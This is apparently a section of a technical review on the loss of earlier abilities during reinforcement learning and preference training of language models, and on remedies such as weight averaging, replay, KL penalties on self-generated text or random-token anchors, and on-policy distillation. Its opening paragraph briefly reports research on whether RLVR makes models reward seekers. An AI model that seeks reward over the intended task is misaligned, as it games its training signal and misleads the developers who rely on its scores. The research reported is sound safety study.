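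*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect. This was a course project on a single model family, so it mainly shows that RLVR doesn't always have this effect. Both studies compared models with different amounts of reinforcement learning, so they don't show whether a wider variety of tasks would make reward-seeking more likely.

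## Can the loss be prevented or reversed, and at what price?

Developers can prevent much of the loss. The most protective methods compare the new model's outputs with the old model's on text outside the training prompts, which takes some extra computation. Limiting changes to the weights is often simpler, but the model then tends to learn less of the new skill. Some scores also recover quickly, so a model can evidently keep an ability that it no longer shows.

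### What each remedy holds in place

The toy policy with two weights shows why it matters what a remedy constrains. Training on prompt A alone moved its weights from $(0, 1)$ to $(2, -1)$, which harmed B, although $(4, 1)$ would have done just as well on A without harming B.

A KL penalty on A can only stop the policy earlier on the straight line between its start and $(2, -1)$. A penalty on the distance from the starting weights has the same limitation, because it pulls the policy straight back towards the start. Averaging the weights from before and after training also gives a point on that line, so the result is the same as stopping training at that point. The midpoint, $(1, 0)$, has 73% success on A and 50% on B.

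Suppose the developer instead penalises any change in the policy's answers to B. Those answers depend only on the second weight, so a strong penalty keeps that weight near 1, and training has to increase the reward by changing the first weight. The policy then moves toward $(4, 1)$. The penalty requires only the old model's answers to B, so the developer doesn't need to know the correct ones.

Real networks don't train along straight lines, so averaging and early stopping can give different results, and only experiments can show which remedy works best.

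### Averaging the old and new weights

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, first released in 2023 and revised in 2024, was an early, broad comparison of methods for reducing the loss. It mainly used OpenLLaMA-3B, a small model with public pretraining data. The team first fine-tuned the model on chat transcripts, then trained it on Anthropic's preference data about helpfulness and harmlessness.

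Most of the experiments used rejection sampling instead of PPO. In each round, the model wrote 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model picked the best answer to each prompt, and the model learned to imitate those best answers. As the reward rose over ten rounds, scores for reading comprehension and translation from French kept falling. Common-sense scores rose at first and then fell.

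The team tried several remedies:

- stopping after two, four, six or eight rounds
- penalising changes to the weights
- LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed
- distillation, here a penalty for changing the model's outputs on the training prompts
- averaging the weights from before and after preference training

All of them reduced forgetting, and all of them lowered the reward. Averaging gave a better trade-off than nearly all the others:

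$$
\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{RLHF}}
$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the model before preference training and $\theta_{\text{RLHF}}$ is the model after it. The method needs no old data and no further training, so a developer can try many values of $\alpha$ with little computation beyond testing each one.

Averaging also beat the KL penalty in a test with PPO. The team tried penalty coefficients of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. The larger ones reduced forgetting, but they lost more reward than averaging did for the same reduction. Coefficients below 0.05 were unusable because training collapsed before reaching its best reward.

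In the main comparison, the team tested most of the remedies by saving the best answers from one run and training the starting model to imitate them. A fixed set of answers often causes more forgetting than newly generated ones do, so the remedies may rank differently in live reinforcement learning.

The paper's recommended setting, $\alpha = 0.2$, is also puzzling. The paper reports no harm to alignment, although by its own formula such a model is four fifths of the way back to where it started. Kumar and colleagues averaged two versions of a 2-billion-parameter vision-language model, from before and after reinforcement learning on route-finding. The averaged model solved fewer than 20% of the problems at any $\alpha$ up to 0.4. Its best result was 71.5%, at $\alpha = 0.6$, compared with 78.7% without averaging. At that setting, its score for counting objects was still 10% below the original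 model's.

The difference may come from how much each model had to learn. The vision-language model could solve only 3.5% of the route-finding problems before training, while OpenLLaMA already answered questions and mostly had to change how it answered them. A developer is better off testing several values of $\alpha$ than copying one from a paper.

### Why some layers average better than others

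The OpenLLaMA team explained the benefit of averaging with a simplified classifier. Suppose two models for similar tasks each rely on $n$ features of the input, $n_o$ of which they share, and each feature fails with probability $p$. Averaging the models then changes accuracy from

$$
F_p\big((1-p)\sqrt{n}\big) \quad\text{to}\quad F_p\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{2}\,(1-p)\,n}{\sqrt{n+n_o}}\right)
$$

where $F_p$ is an increasing function. If the models share no features, the quantity in brackets grows by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, because two separate sets of features seldom fail together. If they share all their features, it doesn't grow at all. Averaging also brings no gain when the tasks are unrelated.

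The early layers of a language model do general work, such as representing words, that helps with both translation and scoring well on a reward model, so the team expected averaging to help most there. They divided the model's 26 layers into three blocks and averaged one block at a time. Averaging only the first eight layers improved both the reward and the scores on other tasks. It also improved both in models trained with PPO and with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses no reward model. These results are stronger evidence than the theory, which describes a much simpler network.

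The team then improved the trade-off further by giving each block its own $\alpha$, chosen to make high-reward answers as likely as possible for a given average $\alpha$. Six or nine blocks worked slightly less well than three, probably because the extra settings overfitted the reward.

The larger tests used existing DPO models. For Zephyr-7B-β, which is based on Mistral-7B, averaging by block raised the reading score from 37.5 to 38.9 and the translation score from 36.6 to 37.2. Its win rate against GPT-4 rose from 8.1% to 9.3%. The gains are small, and the one in win rate could be chance, but there was no sign of a trade-off.

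### Why did replay lose?

Mixing pretraining text into training recovered most of the few-shot performance InstructGPT had lost. In the OpenLLaMA experiments, however, this method did better than weight averaging only on reading comprehension. It did worse on common sense and translation, even with four tokens of pretraining text for every token of preference training.

The team attributed this to poor coverage of the pretraining data. OpenLLaMA was trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, and a small random sample of them may contain very little French. The paper gives the replayed share as about 0.01% in one place and 0.03% in another, but its token counts imply 0.13% for the largest sample. At any of these shares, the sample may have included hardly any examples of some abilities.

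The two results are consistent. OpenAI compared replay with plain PPO but did not test averaging, and its largest model with replay still scored slightly below GPT-3 on translation.

Coverage can't be the whole explanation, because later methods protected models without using any pretraining text. How the model learns from the old text also matters. Both teams trained their models to predict the actual next word in each passage. But OpenLLaMA was already a chat model, which the team wanted to preserve, and training a chat model to continue web pages pulls it back towards an earlier stage.

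### Replaying text the model writes itself

A language model can generate its own replay data. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, tested this in supervised fine-tuning with the following loss:

$$
L = L_{\text{new task}} + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{old}}\,\|\,p_{\text{new}}\big)
$$

The KL divergence here measures how far the model's predictions have moved on the replayed text, whereas the usual penalty measures this on the new task's prompts. Suppose a replayed page contains "The capital of France is a", and the old model gave "Paris" a 90% probability after "is". Ordinary training on the page would raise the probability of "a" and make "Paris" less likely. The KL penalty only discourages the model from moving away from its old probabilities.

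In one experiment, researchers pretrained a 205-million-parameter model on 30 billion tokens of general text, then fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of maths. The model forgot the least with a strong KL penalty, and text it had generated itself limited forgetting as well as the real pretraining data did. Training the model to predict the next words of replayed text was only slightly less effective.

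The difference was much larger for a finished assistant. The team taught Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, and measured forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge. Meta hasn't published Llama's pretraining data, so the team gave the model only the marker that begins a document, and it generated text resembling research papers, stories and code. The KL penalty almost eliminated forgetting, whether it used this text or pretraining data from another open model, OLMo 3. Training the model to predict the next word in the OLMo data caused more forgetting than using no replay. This effect may also help explain why replay did poorly with OpenLLaMA, although that replay used OpenLLaMA's own pretraining data.

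Replay couldn't fully protect models that had little spare capacity. A model with 6 million parameters, trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter, could learn Spanish only by getting somewhat worse at English. A model of the same size trained on only 20 tokens per parameter learned Spanish without getting worse at English. Developers often train small models on a great deal of text because small models are cheap to run, so this limit could matter in practice, although the experiment doesn't show where it lies for large models.

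A low learning rate also reduced forgetting, but halving the rate roughly doubled the number of steps needed. Replay let the team use a high rate and finish sooner, which offset some of the computation needed to process the extra text.

LoRA was less reliable. In the maths experiment, models trained with LoRA learned less and forgot more than models trained with ordinary fine-tuning. But *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports that robot-control models learning a series of tasks by reinforcement learning needed LoRA and large-scale pretraining, as well as on-policy training, to prevent forgetting. LoRA limits the form of an update but not its effect on other tasks, so it isn't surprising that the results vary.

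Marek and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning, and their largest model had 1 billion parameters. The penalty could be added to PPO or GRPO without changing the reward. Luo and colleagues proved that the loss on the old task is limited by how far the model diverges on that task's prompts, which is a reason to expect the penalty to help. Developers already use the model's own text in supervised training. For example, *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes mixing published training data with new answers from the original model.

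### Comparing models on random tokens

Kumar and colleagues found that the replayed text doesn't even have to make sense. Their method, content-free anchoring (CFA), compares the old and new models on sequences of 2,048 random tokens. For most of their tests they used 1,280 such sequences, called anchors. The penalty is

$$
L_{\text{anchor}} = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_t\left[w_t\,\Big\|\sum_v \big(\pi_\theta(v|c_t) - \pi_{\text{ref}}(v|c_t)\big)\,\frac{e_v}{\sqrt d}\Big\|^2\right]
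$$

Here $c_t$ is a stretch of random tokens, $v$ runs over every possible next token, and $e_v$ is the list of $d$ numbers that represents token $v$ inside the model. Words with similar meanings tend to have similar lists, so a shift from "large" to "big" is penalized less than a shift from "large" to "seven". The weight $w_t$ is highest where the old model split its probability among a few likely tokens.

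The random tokens serve only as inputs on which to compare the two models. The information about French or photographs comes from the old model's predictions on those inputs, not from the tokens themselves. Because a network uses the same weights for many inputs, keeping its predictions stable on enough random inputs also limits how far they can drift on others.

The team trained vision-language models of three sizes on three tasks, one task at a time. With CFA, the largest loss on any of ten other benchmarks was between 0.1% and 9.1% of the original score, depending on the model and task. Every other method the team ran on all nine combinations lost at least 36% on some benchmark. On two other model families, CFA reduced the worst loss from 43% to 5% in one and from 48% to 4% in the other.

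The models still learned their new skill with this protection. In the route-finding experiment, the smallest model reached 87.0% with CFA and 78.7% with the same algorithm alone. CFA runs the old model on the anchors only once, before training, and makes each training step take about 11% longer. In the same tests, an ordinary KL penalty made each step take 37% longer.

By contrast, penalties on weight changes sometimes failed badly. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) estimates which weights matter most to the old model and penalizes changes to them. It matched CFA when the smallest model was trained on medical images, but the same training with EWC cut the 4-billion-parameter model's document-reading score from 64.4 to 3.8. Kumar and colleagues blame the importance estimate, which EWC makes once at the start and which was out of date within about 120 steps. With CPO, Luo and colleagues' penalty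 on weight changes, performance fell by up to 65% on one benchmark after the method was adapted to training on a single task.

The team also tried anchors made of real images and text. With 320 anchors, real ones protected the model better than random ones, but with 640, random ones did as well. On six further benchmarks, the model with real anchors kept its ability to read text in images, which the anchors covered. But its worst loss was 30%, compared with 7% for the model with random anchors.

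In the toy example, random anchors spread evenly over all directions would resist every change to the weights equally. They would be equivalent to a penalty on distance from the starting weights, so the policy would still get worse at B while learning A. Kumar and colleagues prove something similar for real models: protecting an ability closely tied to the new task requires anchors relevant to that ability. Most of their results come from single runs, though three repetitions of one experiment led to the same conclusions.

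### Training skills together, in turn or separately

Laboratories that want a model to have many skills also have to decide how to combine the training for each. The simplest approach is to mix all the prompts in one stage of reinforcement learning, as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 did for general tasks. Each skill in the mixture then gets a training signal regularly.

The same training settings may not suit every skill. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that different subjects benefit from KL penalties of different strengths, and that maths sometimes does better with a weak penalty or none. Checking a maths answer is also far quicker than running a program, so in a mixed batch the maths results may have to wait for the code results.

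Training on one subject at a time avoids both problems, but the model may forget earlier subjects. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained Nvidia's models this way, first on human preferences and then on precise instructions, maths, competitive programming and software engineering, in that order. They report that later stages rarely lowered scores from earlier ones. After all five stages, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 19.4 points higher on IFEval than before reinforcement learning, even though three more stages followed the one on instructions. That comparison doesn't show how much the model lost after its peak, and each subject was fairly close to what the model had seen in supervised training.

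*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports that the team's next model did need repair. A well-chosen training order substantially reduced forgetting, but scores still drifted as the number of training environments grew. Some training with automatic checks shortened the model's reasoning, which could lower its maths scores, and training on human preferences could make it worse at following instructions.

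Keeping some old problems in the training mix is a compromise that adds little training time. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) describes training CompassMax-V3 first on code, maths and instructions, then adding online shopping, tool use and general questions. In the second phase, the developers kept only the medium and hard problems from the first, to save time and prevent forgetting.

A third approach is to train a specialist model for each skill, then teach all the skills to a single model. In on-policy distillation, this single model, the student, writes an answer, and a specialist, the teacher, gives its own probabilities for every token in it. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The student therefore learns from answers it wrote itself, and gets a signal for every token instead of one reward for the whole answer.

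In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek trained its specialists with GRPO, then used on-policy distillation in place of V3.2's mixed reinforcement learning stage. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Nvidia used the same method to recover lost performance. The teachers were the checkpoints that had scored best in each category during the model's own training. Both companies still rely on reinforcement learning for new skills and use distillation to combine those skills in one model.

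On-policy distillation needs prompts for each skill and a good teacher, but not the teacher's training data. *Recovering General Capabilities via Uncertainty-Calibrated Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses it when the original general data are unavailable. However, the student can still forget if it learns from teachers one after another. In an experiment in *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a student learned planning from three teachers in turn and forgot severely unless the teachers planned in similar ways.

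Training on the student's own (on-policy) answers may also matter less when combining specialist models than in ordinary fine-tuning. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) found that well-tuned training on the teachers' answers could recover their abilities about as well. This fits the digit experiment in *RL's Razor*, where imitating a network trained by reinforcement learning caused no more forgetting than reinforcement learning itself. A possible reason is that a specialist trained from the same base model as the student writes answers to which the student already assigns fairly high probability.

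| Remedy | Data needed | Extra cost | Effect on the new skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty on training prompts | None | 37% more time per step in Kumar and colleagues' tests | Often lowers the reward |
| Averaging weights | None | Testing several averages | Little reported after DPO; 7 points lost in route-finding |
| Replay of pretraining text | The original text | Doubled InstructGPT's training time | Lower reward, but similar human ratings |
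| KL penalty on self-generated text | None | Writing the text and comparing both models on it | Small, if the model has spare capacity |
| Random anchors | None | 11% more time per step | No loss in route-finding |
| On-policy distillation | Prompts for each skill | Training the teachers, then a further stage | Limited by the teachers |

The methods' drawbacks were measured on different models, so they can't be compared exactly. Among methods that need no old data, comparing outputs on self-generated text or random tokens has had the best results so far. But nobody has published a direct comparison of the two, or a test of either on a very large model.

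### Does a lower score mean that the ability is gone?

A model may do worse on a test because it has lost an ability, or because it no longer uses the ability when asked in the usual way. Some researchers call the second case spurious forgetting. If a few examples in the prompt restore the score, the ability must still be in the weights. If the examples don't help, the ability may still be there, because a different prompt might have worked.

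Averaging brings back some of the old model's weights, and distillation brings back its answers. Both repairs are useful, but a model that improves afterwards may have regained the skill from those weights or answers, so the improvement doesn't show that the skill survived training. Ding and colleagues' experiment, which recovered lost maths accuracy by undoing changes to certain neurons, has the same limitation.

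Adding worked examples to the prompt recovered little of InstructGPT's loss on SQuADv2, but Fu and colleagues' reasoning model met many more constraints when they repeated the instructions just before the answer.

A change in format can look like a serious loss. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO on questions about company filings, using LoRA and an extra loss term that kept the preferred answers likely. One test required the model to extract a company, a section and a date. Partway through one run, the model scored 55% under a strict scorer because it had begun to write "1" where the expected answer was "Item 1". It scored 98% under a scorer that accepted both.

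Yuan then used the more lenient scoring to see which of three tasks suffered most over eight runs:

| Task, after DPO | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting details from a filing | 97.5 | 97.0 | −0.5 |
| Choosing a software tool and its inputs | 98.8 | 95.2 | −3.5 |
| Sorting a question into one of five categories | 93.8 | 63.6 | −30.2 |

About two thirds of the preference data favored long analytical answers over shorter, vaguer ones. Performance fell most on the sorting task, perhaps because it requires a single label. Missing data can't explain the pattern alone, because neither sorting nor extraction appeared in the preference data, yet performance on extraction hardly fell. The link to answer style is a guess, since there were only three tasks.

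Part of the loss in sorting came from formatting. By the end of training, 10.6% of the model's answers were not valid labels, and some were labels it had invented, such as one for a company's quarterly revenue. Another 25.8% were valid labels for the wrong category. Before DPO, only 6.3% of its answers had been wrong for any reason, so wrong categories account for at least 19.5 points of the 30-point loss. Yuan didn't try to restore the score, so even these errors don't prove that the model could no longer tell the categories apart.

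Brief retraining can recover much of a lost score. *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* describes how fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on a company's internal documents lowered its score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, from 85 to 79. On-policy distillation from the earlier model, using unrelated prompts, raised it to 83. Since the prompts didn't directly teach the tested instructions, the model had probably kept much of the ability, though the earlier model's answers could still have shown it how to follow instructions in general.

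Further training on a different task may not restore a lost ability. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to imitate long maths solutions. Its score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, fell from 73.9 to 54.4. Reinforcement learning on maths then improved its maths but left IFEval at 53.9. The maths reward didn't depend on following general instructions, so it provided no signal for restoring that ability.

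The team largely avoided the loss by applying PPO's clipping to the supervised training. The IFEval score stayed at 73.0, and the average maths score was 47.0, compared with 48.0 for ordinary training. But when the team began with a short period of ordinary training before switching on the clipping, IFEval ended at 55.1. The early training had evidently caused most of the drop, and the clipped training afterwards didn't reverse it. Some of the drop could come from a new tendency to write long solutions rather than a lost ability, since the test cut off answers at 4,096 tokens.

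In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Pollanen (2026) argues that damage from DPO can persist after the pressure that caused it is relaxed. Pollanen trained copies of Mistral-7B for 200 steps with $\beta = 0.02$, then 200 more with $\beta = 0.01$, and trained other copies only at 0.01, for 200 steps. On three logic questions, the copies trained only at 0.01 favoured the right answers by an average of 0.29 on a log-probability scale, while those that started at 0.02 favoured the wrong answers by 0.12.

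This is weak evidence of lasting damage. The test had only three logic questions and five runs, and the models that did worse had trained for twice as long. A run of 400 steps at 0.01 would have been a fairer comparison. It is also unclear whether the pressure was relaxed. Pollanen treats a higher $\beta$ as stronger pressure, but in the usual derivation of DPO, $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty, so lowering it lets the model move farther from its starting point. The second stage was more of the same preference training, so the experiment can't show whether examples in the prompt or a little training on logic would have restored the score.
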